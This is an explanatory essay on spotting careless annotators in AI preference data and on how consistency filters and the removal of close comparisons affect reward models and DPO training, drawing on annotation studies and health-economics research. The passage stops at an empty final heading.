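Records of what annotators read provide more direct evidence of attention than how long they took. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 1,000 response pairs, each judged by three annotators. The 300 participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, each chose the more helpful response in ten pairs. The software blurred the text until participants moved the mouse over the words, so it could record what they read and in what order.

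In 54% of trials, annotators went back to a section they had already left, most often to the response they ended up choosing. Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while moving back and forth between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. Disagreeing annotators also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. This suggests that disagreement often comes from annotators hesitating over a difficult choice. If carelessness were the main cause, we would expect them to read faster and go back less often.

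These patterns are averages, and the differences are too small to classify a single judgment. The study also measured agreement between people, and nobody judged the same pair twice, so its results may not apply to cases where one annotator reverses a judgment. de Langis and colleagues suggest flagging abnormally fast reading as a possible sign of poor work. This is sensible for extreme cases, but in their data the annotators who agreed read faster than those who disagreed.

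The share of words an annotator uncovered also didn't predict agreement, averaging 58% among those who agreed and 57% among those who disagreed. People skipped more of the response they rejected, mostly near its end, presumably because they had already seen enough. A manager should therefore tolerate responses that the annotator didn't finish reading and look for ones the annotator never opened. De Langis and colleagues dropped the 1.9% of trials in which a participant had read less than 10% of the words.

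Blurring the text slows people down, which some participants in a pilot study complained about, so it works better for a short follow-up with a flagged annotator than for everyday work.

### Asking for reasons

An answer that looks careless may have a reason the test's designer didn't think of. Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, asked people to think aloud while they completed a discrete choice experiment about health care. The experiment included standard tests of rationality, such as whether people prefer an option that is better on paper. Some participants who failed these tests gave sensible reasons for their choices as they thought aloud.

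Some participants assumed that a more expensive medical test would be of higher quality. One, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *think aloud a tool for experimental economists* (2009), cited the saying "pay cheap, pay dear". Another was unemployed and couldn't afford either option, so they stopped considering the cost. Ryan and colleagues found that others focused on a single feature because they cared about it a great deal, though they had seemed to be taking a shortcut.

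An annotator can fail a known-answer question while paying attention. She may pick the less detailed response because the user's spelling suggests a child, while the answer key marks the more detailed one as correct. Her answer then doesn't show that she was careless. If the company would still prefer the more detailed response, she needs clearer instructions.

Written reasons can also reveal a mistake. In *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, 8 of 274 respondents to a health survey chose a plainly worse option. One picked the more expensive program and gave "costs less" as the reason, which suggests a misreading. But most of the eight gave detailed explanations that the researchers could not call irrational.

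An annotator's reason that contradicts their choice is fairly strong evidence of a mistake. A plausible reason is weaker evidence of attention, because people readily explain choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 annotators choose between chatbot responses and then justify each choice. On four of the 20 trials, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as their choice. The annotators missed 91% of these swaps. Their justifications for the swapped responses were as long as those for their actual choices and took as long to write.

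The page in Wu's experiment showed only one response, which made the swap harder to notice. A manager can avoid part of the problem by showing both responses, hiding the earlier answer and asking the annotator to talk while she decides, as Ryan and colleagues did. Her comments will show whether she has read the responses and understood the instructions, even if they don't fully explain her choice. However, the manager still can't tell whether she read as carefully when she gave her earlier answer unobserved.

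### How many flagged annotators are careless

Suppose 20 of a company's 200 annotators are careless, and a flip-rate screen catches 80% of the careless annotators but wrongly flags 15% of the careful ones. It flags 43 people, 16 careless and 27 careful. A manager who removed everyone flagged would remove more careful annotators than careless ones, because the company had nine times as many careful annotators to begin with.

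The manager then gives those 43 people a set of known-answer questions, which also catches 80% of careless annotators but wrongly flags only 5% of careful ones. If the two tests make errors independently, about 14 people remain flagged, and about 13 of them are careless.

| Group | Careless | Careful | Share careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotators | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Flagged by the flip-rate screen | 16 | 27 | 37% |
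| Flagged by both, with independent errors | 12.8 | 1.4 | 90% |
| Flagged by both, with fully shared false alarms | 12.8 | 9 | 59% |

The last row shows what can happen when the same problem makes careful people fail both checks. The known-answer questions would wrongly flag nine of the 180 careful annotators if all of them were tested. If those nine are all among the 27 whom the screen already flagged, the final list has about 22 names, two in five of them careful. The known-answer check is no less accurate overall, but all the careful annotators it wrongly flags are now people it was supposed to clear.

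Two checks can share a cause other than inattention, which is easy to overlook. An annotator given close comparisons will often flip and often disagree with an expert, so expert disagreement on those same items adds little evidence beyond a high flip rate. Poor command of the language, or a fault that shows the responses in the wrong order on a phone, can cause both flips and wrong answers to golden questions. Using the item-adjusted flip rate removes batch difficulty as a shared cause, and running the known-answer check on another day with different items removes a few more. The manager can also look for shared causes by giving both checks to staff whose work she trusts. If the people who fail one tend to fail the other, the errors aren't independent.

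The result also depends on how common carelessness is. If only four of the 200 annotators were careless, about four annotators would fail both independent checks, and one or two of them would be careful. A second check also can't catch careless annotators whom the flip-rate screen missed, because only flagged annotators take it.

### Talk, re-ask, then exclude

Most of the people on the first list are careful, so the manager should start with checks that won't harm a careful annotator. She can rule out a software fault, then ask the annotator to explain her reasoning on some of the doubtful items. If the annotator has misread the instructions, she needs retraining, and if several people have misread them in the same way, the instructions need rewriting. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri et al., 2026) likewise gives two remedies for answers that result from a measurement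 failure, which are fixing the instrument or screening annotators.

A few days later, the manager tests the annotator again by mixing new known-answer questions and new repeats into her normal work. Her flip rate will probably fall even if the conversation achieved nothing, because some people are flagged through bad luck that is unlikely to recur. The manager should therefore compare the new rate with colleagues' rates on the same items, and not treat a drop from the old rate as proof that retraining worked. In the meantime, the manager can set aside the annotator's recent judgments and ask someone else to redo the important ones.

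Excluding an annotator is reasonable if she fails again on items with obvious answers after being told what was wrong and given a chance to correct it. The manager should write down the rule before looking at the results, for example two or more mistakes in 30 new questions together with too many flips on clear items. However, if an account answers every long item within a second, the company can suspend it during the investigation.

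Health economists are often more lenient. *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications* kept everyone who failed its tests, partly because such tests are poor at detecting real irrationality. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, between 3% and 8% of each group of students chose a plainly worse job, and the researchers kept them because the choice might follow a legitimate rule. But an annotator may supply thousands of judgments, while a survey respondent answers a few questions once. Keeping a careless annotator therefore does more harm, and the company has many more chances to test her before deciding whether to remove her.

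The manager should record the reason for each removal separately. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. An incomplete pair isn't the annotator's fault, and the combined total doesn't show how many judgments were excluded for inattention. Ending an annotator's future work is also a separate decision from deleting her past judgments, because deletion changes the mix of comparisons left in the data.

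## What a consistency filter deletes

A developer can filter judgments without investigating individual annotators. She shows each item to the same annotator twice and keeps the label only if the two answers agree. This can remove careless work, but it also removes close comparisons, at a rate the noise model predicts, because attentive annotators contradict themselves on those too.

### Which labels survive

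An annotator who picks the better response with probability p picks it twice with probability p², and picks the worse one twice with probability (1 - p)². The filter therefore keeps the item with probability

p² + (1 - p)²

| Margin | Kept if two answers must agree | Kept if three must agree | Better response's share of all answers | Better response's share of labels kept by the two-answer rule |
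|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 29% | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 61% | 41% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 79% | 69% | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 91% | 86% | 95% | 99.8% |

Suppose half the items in a dataset have a margin of 0.5 and half have a margin of 3. If a filter keeps only items whose two answers agree, the items with the smaller margin make up 37% of what remains. If three answers must agree, they make up 25%.

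The filter also makes the surviving preferences look stronger than they are. In the noise model, the odds of picking the better response, p/(1 - p), equal exp(m), where m is the margin. Among the kept labels, the odds are p²/(1 - p)², or exp(2m), so an item with a margin of 1 looks like an item with a margin of 2. Requiring three matching answers instead of two triples the apparent margin.

The labels that the filter keeps are more accurate. At a margin of 1, they match the annotator's preference 88% of the time, compared with 73% for a single answer, which makes them more useful to a developer who only wants to know which response is better. But a reward model estimates the size of the gap between two responses from how often people choose the weaker one, and the filter removes most of those choices.

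### Guesses that survive

Two random guesses agree half the time, so a consistency filter keeps half of a pure guesser's labels, and those are as random as the ones it removes.

Suppose a tenth of the annotators guess on every item, the rest are careful, and the items are the same mixture of margins 0.5 and 3. The two-answer filter deletes 30% of the labels, and five out of six of the deleted labels come from careful annotators. The filter reduces the share of guesses from 10% to 7% overall, but only to 9.5% on the close items, because careful annotators contradict themselves there nearly as often as guessers do.

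The filter works much better against occasional lapses on obvious items. An annotator who guesses a fifth of the time mislabels obvious items 10% of the time, but she mislabels the same item on both showings only 1% of the time, so about 1.2% of her labels on those items are wrong after filtering. A developer could get most of this benefit by applying the rule only to items with an obvious answer, where it would delete few close comparisons.

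### When the filter only stretches the scores

Doubling every log-odds can be fairly harmless. If the developer repeats every item, all annotators have the same margins, and the reward model can fit every gap, then the gap between any two scores doubles and the ranking of the responses stays the same. She still has to allow for the doubling in the next stage of training. Developers usually penalize the language model for drifting too far from its original behavior, and doubling the scores has the same effect as halving that penalty.

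Filtering becomes a problem when it doubles some gaps but not others. If a developer repeats and filters only the poetry items, the gaps between poems double and the rest stay the same. A slight preference for rhyme, with a margin of 1, then counts as much as a preference for an accurate tax answer with a margin of 2.

Filtering every item doesn't solve this if annotators disagree with each other. On one item, 60% of annotators might firmly prefer response A and 40% firmly prefer B. Nobody flips, so the filter keeps every label and A's share stays at 60%. On another item, every annotator might waver and pick A 60% of the time. The filter keeps only 52% of those labels, and A's share rises to 69%. Before filtering, the reward model would have given both items the same gap between A and B. After filtering, it gives the second item a gap twice as large, so the wavering annotators appear to prefer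 A more strongly than the group with firm but opposing preferences.

The two-answer rule can't change which response is ahead on a single item, because every contradictory pair it discards contains one vote for each side, but a rule that requires three matching answers can. Suppose 80% of annotators slightly prefer A, with a margin of 0.5, and 20% strongly prefer B, with a margin of 3. A wins 51% of all answers but only 47% of the labels that survive the three-answer rule, because most of the people who slightly prefer A don't give the same answer all three times.

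Close comparisons also tend to cluster, for instance where honesty conflicts with kindness. Suppose half the items are factual questions and half are requests for comfort. Annotators prefer the shorter response by a margin of 3 on the factual questions, and the longer one by a margin of 0.5 on the requests for comfort. A simple reward model that applies one rule about length to both topics will predict that people choose the shorter response 67% of the time without a filter, 73% after the two-answer filter, and 79% after the three-answer filter. On requests for comfort, annotators choose the shorter response 38% of the time. A larger model could learn a separate rule for each topic, but the filter leaves it fewer examples of the rule for comfort, which is harder to learn.

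### Inconsistency without planted repeats

A developer can also delete all of an inconsistent annotator's labels. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent annotators in two existing datasets and tested the effect of removing them from one of the datasets. Both datasets contain ratings of single texts, not choices between two responses.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, 1,396 of whom talked with 21 language models. These participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers wanted raters to disagree, so they aimed to draw 64% of the prompts from the middle three of eleven levels of harm.

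Neither team deliberately repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They measured similarity with software that gives identical texts a score of 1, and kept pairs that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

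Many of these pairs are poor evidence that a rater changed their mind. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other 70 pairs with identical prompts, the person gave different responses different scores, as raters are supposed to do.

The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from just seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven to be equivalent in meaning and four to differ in harmfulness. In one of the four, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps about pupils. The average ratings were 28 and 51. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the annotator had rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as Ghafouri and colleagues' own analysis said she should. (Their main text and appendix define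 this category differently, but only the appendix's definition fits the total of 240.)

An appendix repeats the count with other similarity cutoffs and other thresholds for the difference in scores, and inconsistency remains common throughout. For PRISM, the rate is about 55% at every cutoff, including 0.9, where the main analysis found 20%. The appendix draws on 43,933 pairs and the main analysis on 683, and the paper doesn't explain how the two pools differ. Changing the cutoff also can't show whether an annotator had a change of mind or responded sensibly to a different text.

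### Forty-four identical responses

The paper's strictest test uses PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 such cases with scores at least 15 points apart and sorted them by hand. They looked for non-attitudes, constructed preferences (formed on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind) and measurement artifacts (such as a misunderstood task).

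| Classification | Cases | Average difference in score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

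The number 44 can't serve as a flip rate because it excludes identical responses that received similar scores, and the paper doesn't report how many there were.

The classification also rests largely on what the text was about. Ghafouri and colleagues reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting, and they classified all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar content as non-attitudes. But this puts someone who scored the greeting without reading it in the same category as someone who read it and had no opinion. They acknowledge that they couldn't observe what raters were thinking and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

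Some of the 44 may be cases where a participant saw two identical replies in the same turn and rated only one. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants saw two responses from the same model side by side, and a model can easily produce the same short reply twice. Kirk and colleagues also found a spike in the scores at 50, which they attributed to people not moving the slider. A participant who dragged one slider to 100 and ignored the other would produce scores of 100 and 50. One of the published non-attitudes, a reply to a thank-you message, has exactly those scores. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the ratings as coming from different occasions, but none of their listed filtering steps removes duplicates from the same turn. PRISM records the turn of every response, so anyone with the data could check.

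### Whether inattention explains the differences

Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and who rate unambiguous items consistently, and that it varies with the wording and type of content. This is their reply to the objection that their annotators weren't paying attention.

Passing the attention checks is weak evidence that a participant rated carefully throughout. Li and colleagues included three checks, each telling participants to give a rating within a certain range, and dropped the 8 of 108 people who failed any. If the range was 40 to 60, someone who guessed on a fifth of her ratings would still pass all three about 60% of the time.

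The variation between items is more convincing. One of the three equivalent pairs is two harmless questions about where executives at the bank Goldman Sachs went to college and what they studied. Only 5% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart, compared with 22% for two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app and 24% for two about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Careless ratings should have shown up on the bank questions too. Their average rating was 6, and a random score would differ from 6 by more than 30 points about 64% of the time, so guessing on roughly 4% of ratings would produce the 5%. Inattention can explain only a small part of the differences on the other two pairs.

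The rest are not necessarily flips. One of the app prompts says "without exploiting them" and the other asks for "detailed steps", and a careful reader might consistently find the second more worrying. The reactor prompts received average ratings of 80 and 65, which suggests that many annotators responded to the wording in the same way. If they would respond that way again next week, a filter based on true repeats would keep their ratings.

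Li and colleagues' tests also suggest that many of the ratings reflect stable individual views. They gave GPT-4.1, a language model, 100 of one person's ratings and asked it to predict that person's other 50. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with 25 when they gave it the group's average ratings. Some of the improvement may come from learning how high or low a person tends to score, but a person's ratings would not help if they were unrelated to each other.

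### The 13-point gap in harm ratings

To analyze what filtering does to the data, Ghafouri and colleagues switched to another measure of inconsistency. They used language models to sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variance of her ratings by the variance expected in a random selection of her ratings. A ratio well below 1 means that she rates prompts on the same theme similarly. Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was -0.65. They conclude that inconsistency is not neutral noise, because the inconsistent annotators are also more permissive.

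But nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the ratio can't show whether annotators would change their answers. It mainly measures how widely an annotator's ratings vary within a theme. The prompts vary in harmfulness by design, so someone who carefully distinguishes a mild privacy question from a dangerous one will get a higher ratio than someone who rates both as very harmful.

Suppose two annotators read five prompts about child safety. One is strict and rates them 95, 100, 100, 100 and 100, while the other rates them 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100. If the expected variance is 1,000 for both, their ratios of observed to expected variance are 0.005 and 0.56. The strict annotator looks more than a hundred times as consistent, although both might repeat their own ratings exactly next week. Her ratings vary less because they are at or near the top of the scale, which leaves them little room to vary.

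Dividing by each annotator's usual variance corrects for people who bunch all their ratings together, but not for people who bunch only the serious prompts at the top. The same problem arises at the bottom of the scale, where a permissive annotator may give every mild prompt a zero, but there it would push the correlation the other way. The published results don't show how much of the 13-point gap comes from the ends of the scale, and the robustness checks cover only how common inconsistency is. Asking the same people to rate the same prompts again would settle this.

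Even on this measure, inconsistency depends more on the theme than on the person. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, annotators' demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variance in the ratio, so a company couldn't use them to screen for inconsistent annotators when hiring. Differences between themes account for about half of the remaining variance, and differences between annotators for about 11%.

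### How many verdicts changed

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out high-inconsistency annotators shifts mean ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Both figures overstate the filter's effect.

The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves of the pool, so removing one half moves the pool's average by 6.6 points. The filter's cutoff was the median, which means it removed half the annotators, although the discussion section describes it as removing "only the most inconsistent annotators". If it had removed only a tenth of them, and they had differed from the rest by the same 13.2 points, the average would have moved by 1.3 points.

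To count changed verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and recorded whether most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7% of the prompts, so the headline figure apparently includes the 11 verdicts that changed when the more consistent annotators were left out.

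Some of the 17 would probably have changed anyway. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, and a small shift in the average can change the result for a prompt whose ratings lie around 50. Any two halves of the pool would disagree on a few of those prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report a comparison with random halves.

The analysis still gives a good reason not to treat removing annotators as routine cleaning. Whatever the ratio measures, selecting on it favors people who see more harm. A developer may want a stricter chatbot, but nothing in the data shows that the stricter half of the annotators is right, and she should make that choice openly. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that filtering before training may discard valid information along with noise. They suggest giving doubtful judgments less weight instead, and leave open whether either approach produces a better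 reward model.

### The same argument in health economics

Health economists had a similar dispute twenty years earlier. Researchers who ran discrete choice experiments sometimes deleted answers they considered irrational. These came from people who turned down an option that offered more of something good, or who seemed to decide based only on one feature, such as price.

Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, advised caution about deletion because some answers labelled "irrational" may not be. Deleting them can remove valid preferences, bias the sample and reduce statistical power. In 2009, Ryan and colleagues supported the point about valid preferences when they heard sensible reasons from people who had failed rationality tests.

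Under the noise model, deleting inconsistent answers can bias a sample even if everyone pays attention. Suppose half the patients in a survey prefer the safer of two drugs by a margin of 3 and half by a margin of 0.5, so the average margin is 1.75. The researchers ask each patient to choose again and delete everyone whose answer changes. The average margin among the remaining patients is 2.08, so safety appears 19% more important even though no patient's underlying preference has changed.

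Lancsar and Louviere also point to evidence that random utility theory, the family of models that includes the noise model, may be able to handle such answers without deletion. Under the noise model, an attentive person with a margin of 3 picks the worse option 5% of the time, so one odd choice doesn't contradict the model.

The best argument for deletion is that the same model treats a guess as a sign of weak preference, so if enough respondents guess, every feature in the survey will seem less important than it is. Survey researchers usually can't retest respondents they doubt, so they have to choose between keeping the guesses and deleting some honest answers.

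The number of honest answers researchers lose depends on the test. If they repeat a choice with a margin of 1 and delete everyone who flips, they lose 39% of attentive respondents and 50% of guessers, which is hardly better than deleting people at random. With a margin of 5, they lose about 1% of attentive respondents and still remove half of the guessers. The objection to deletion is therefore much stronger for repeats of close choices than for questions with an obvious answer. It still applies to those questions, because an answer that looks obvious to the researcher may not be obvious to the patient.

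Excluding people changes an average by the share removed multiplied by the difference between them and those who stay. Removing 5% of respondents whose answers are 20% higher than everyone else's changes the average by about 1%. Researchers can't know the difference in advance, so they should calculate it. SurveyEngine's *Adding consistency checks to a patient preference DCE*, a guide to running discrete choice experiments, recommends reporting the results both with and without the people who failed, and describing how those people differ from the rest. A developer who filters preference data can do the same and also report the share of items she deleted in each topic. If the filter deleted 10% of the factual questions and half of the requests for comfort, anyone who uses the data will know that more of the close comparisons were lost from the requests for comfort.

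## How removing close comparisons changes reward models

Some close comparisons add almost nothing to a reward model's training, but others are the best evidence of how people weigh one quality against another, so the harm from deleting them depends on which ones are deleted. In most published experiments, results improved when researchers removed "hard" pairs. But the researchers defined "hard" in several different ways, and hardly any of them checked how the trained model then handled close comparisons.

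### Near copies and trade-offs

Suppose a reward model scores a response by multiplying its accuracy by one weight and its thoroughness by another, then adding the results. This is a linear reward model, and training it means finding the weights. If the responses differ on only one quality, a single judgment carries this much information about that quality's weight:

p(1 - p) × d²

The Fisher information an item provides about a quality's weight is p(1 - p)d², where p is the probability that the annotator picks the first response and d is the difference between the responses on that quality. If one kind of item provides twice as much information as another, the developer needs half as many of them to estimate the weight equally well. The p(1 - p) factor is largest, at 0.25, when the annotator is indifferent, and falls to about 0.02 at a margin of 4. But d² is close to zero when the responses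 are nearly identical.

With two weights, a developer also wants to know how much more accuracy counts than thoroughness. The same formula gives the information about the difference between the weights if d is half the result of subtracting the thoroughness difference from the accuracy difference. The table assumes that the true weights are both 1.

| Pair | Accuracy difference | Thoroughness difference | Margin | Information about the difference between the weights |
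|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near copies | 0.1 | -0.1 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Short accurate answer against long thorough one | 2 | -2 | 0 | 1 |
| One answer more accurate, both equally thorough | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.10 |
| One answer better on both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The top two rows are both exact ties, but the trade-off provides 400 times as much information as the near copies. If annotators split evenly between a short accurate answer and a long thorough one, the developer learns that they value two points of accuracy as much as two points of thoroughness. She learns nothing about how they weigh the two from a pair in which one answer is both more accurate and more thorough, no matter how strongly they prefer it.

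Filters differ in how many of these trade-offs they keep. The two-answer rule keeps half of the exact ties, still split evenly between the two qualities, so a linear model can learn from them how to weigh one quality against the other. A rule that discards every pair with a small score gap removes all of these ties.

### One label on a tie

Most items in a preference dataset have a single judgment, so even a tie is recorded as a win for one response. Training then pushes the two scores apart with a strength equal to one minus the model's predicted probability of the recorded choice. This strength is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 0.02 when it leads by 4. It never reaches zero, so training on that item alone would keep widening the gap.

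In a linear model, a single near-tie can't shift the weights much if the data contain hundreds of other trade-offs and half go each way. A large neural network has enough parameters to fit each item separately. If the winner of one near-tie happened to use bullet points, the network may learn to score bullet points higher everywhere. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar from early experiments. Reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format, although the paper describes these observations as under-studied.

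Close pairs cause another problem in direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that skips the reward model. DPO trains the language model to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The model can do this while making both less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls further. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and it often happens when the two responses are similar.

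Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, used DPO to train models on 2,000 pairs of responses that an AI model had rated equally, so the choice of winner in each pair was arbitrary. A Llama model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 10.2% to 6.3% after training on pairs of good responses, and to 7.6% after training on pairs of bad ones. A Mistral model's win rate rose slightly, from 1.2% to 2.4% with good pairs and 1.9% with bad pairs. Training on arbitrary winners can therefore leave a model worse than no preference training, but it doesn't always.

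### Experiments in favor of filtering

The experiment closest to a consistency filter used an AI judge. Devine (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, collected responses from seven language models to 2,714 prompts in 62 languages and had GPT-4 rank each set of seven five times, with the responses shuffled each time. Only 8.4% of top-ranked responses came first in all five rankings. Devine then trained language models on all the prompts or on the 25%, 50% or 75% whose rankings agreed most, and tested them in six languages on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark graded out of 10 by GPT-4-Turbo.

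| Training prompts | Average MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| All | 7.71 |
| Most consistent 75% | 7.78 |
| Most consistent 50% | 7.91 |
| Most consistent 25% | 7.84 |
| Random 50% | 7.47 |

The random half is the most useful baseline because it contains as much data as the consistent half. Training on the consistent half gave better results in all six languages, by 0.44 points on average. A comparison counted as "hard" here if one judge's verdicts on it conflicted, so this experiment comes closest of these to testing flips by a single annotator. But the judge was a machine, and the order of the responses may have caused some of its reversals.

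The result may also be less stable than it looks in the table. On Belebele, a reading test that needs no AI grader, the model trained on the consistent half scored 60.2%, while those trained on the top quarter and top three quarters scored 66.9% and 66.2%. Consistency can't easily explain why the middle setting did worst, so chance differences between training runs may be large. Filtering to the consistent half also changed the mix of languages, keeping 73% of the Greek prompts but only 29% of the Spanish ones.

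Devine's reason for filtering applies mainly to near copies. His example is a question about the capital of France with three answers that all give Paris in different words. Deleting such items does little harm, because there was hardly anything to learn from them. His experiment doesn't show how filtering affects a model's handling of trade-offs, because the chat benchmark he used doesn't measure it.

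Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, make a mathematical argument for clear preferences. They study regret, the reward lost by picking the response the model scores highest instead of the one that is really best. Without assuming anything about how clear preferences are, their upper limit on regret is proportional to the cube root of the squared error in the scores. If the best response usually wins by a wide margin, the exponent rises from one third toward one. For a squared error of 0.001, and ignoring constants, the limit falls from 0.1 toward 0.001. It falls because a small error in the scores seldom changes which response ranks first when the true gap is wide.

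That theorem describes how clear the choices are when people use the model, and deleting close pairs from the training data does not make those choices clearer.

Luo and colleagues also ran simulations with 16,384 training comparisons. In 10% to 80% of the comparisons, they replaced the true probability of each choice with a random value between 40% and 60%. Regret rose as they replaced more of them. An item that people would decide 95 to 5 got a nearly random label. The "hard" comparisons in these simulations are therefore corrupted ones, and the results show the damage from careless answers to clear items. To test filtering, the researchers would have had to leave the true probabilities unchanged and compare training with and without the genuine near-ties.

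### Pairs that a model gets wrong

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measure a pair's difficulty by a model's loss, the penalty for giving a low probability to the recorded choice. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and used each model to compute the loss on every pair in the other half. After three such splits, they averaged the losses and trained a new model on only the easiest pairs, a method they call Selective DPO. On UltraFeedback, a large public dataset with AI ratings, they kept the easiest 50%. A Mistral model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9%, and a Llama model's rose from 15.5% to 25.3%.

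A high loss means that the model's scores contradict the annotator's label, not that the comparison was close. If the model scores two responses equally, its loss is 0.69 whichever one the annotator chose, which puts exact ties somewhere in the middle of the difficulty ranking. The loss is higher only when the model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. This may happen because the label is wrong, the annotator had unusual taste, or the chosen response was better in a way the model's scores don't reflect.

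To test whether the hard pairs were mislabeled, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40%. Performance still dropped when the model trained on them. The researchers conclude that label errors are not the main cause and that the pairs exceed the model's capacity. In support, they found that the best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Reversing labels would also fail to help if the pairs were ties, since either label on a tie is arbitrary. But if capacity is the problem, a filter that suits a smaller model will discard pairs that a larger one could use.

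Other filtering experiments also use a model to assess the pairs. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model labeled pairs for training a larger one. Using only the 30% of labels the small model was most confident about raised the larger model's average score from 66.7 to 70.0. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model agreed with the recorded choice on only 70% to 80% of pairs in four of five public datasets. They think this is partly because some responses were nearly identical. They built a mixture 30% smaller than the best of the five datasets, and models trained on it did better on important benchmarks. But they also removed redundant items and poorly written prompts, so the gain can't be attributed to removing close pairs alone.

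### Learning from hard pairs without comparing them

The experiments in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* only partly support keeping close comparisons, despite the title. Pang and colleagues called a pair difficult when an AI model gave its two responses similar ratings. They divided UltraFeedback into three levels of difficulty and used DPO to train a Llama model separately on 5,000 pairs from each. The model did best with the largest rating gaps and worst with the smallest. This agrees with *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), in which reward models trained on "robust" preferences generalized better than those trained on ambiguous ones. Neither result settles whether close pairs are useful when mixed with clearer ones. A model trained only on trade-offs may never learn that accuracy is good, but a model that has learned this may still need to see trade-offs.

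Pang and colleagues then tried another use for the hard pairs. Their method, MixDPO, sorts pairs from easy to hard and applies DPO to those with a rating gap of at least 0.5. For the remaining 7,387 pairs, it uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which drops the comparison and trains the language model to reproduce the chosen response. The table compares MixDPO with Selective DPO. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, followed by the win rate corrected for response length.

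| Experiment | DPO on all pairs | Selective DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Mistral | 12.5% / 15.1% | 28.9% / 27.1% | |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama | 15.5% / 18.2% | 25.3% / 24.9% | |
| Pang and colleagues, Mistral | 4.7% / 5.1% | 5.5% / 3.9% | 6.7% / 7.7% |
| Pang and colleagues, Llama | 16.8% / 9.4% | 30.4% / 8.9% | 36.7% / 14.4% |

The two teams used different setups, so results should be compared only within a row. In Pang and colleagues' tests, removing hard pairs nearly doubled the Llama model's raw win rate but did not improve its length-corrected win rate. Much of the apparent benefit of filtering in those tests may therefore come from longer responses, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge their own method also tends to produce. MixDPO improved both win rates, but on Arena-Hard, another benchmark, the Llama model won 16.6% of comparisons with MixDPO and 20.4%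 with plain DPO.

Pang and colleagues also trained models identically on the easy pairs, then either continued with DPO on the hard pairs, stopped, or switched to imitating the chosen responses in the hard pairs. Imitation gave a clearly better length-corrected win rate than stopping. The hard pairs were therefore useful, but the model learned from the text of the chosen responses. Imitation ignores the rejected response, so it can't teach the model that the two responses were nearly equal. It also works only for language models, because a reward model produces scores rather than text.

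The benefit was limited to the closest pairs. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold to 1.5, so that about half of the data was used for imitation, the raw win rate fell to 2.6%.

### What the Skywork filter removed

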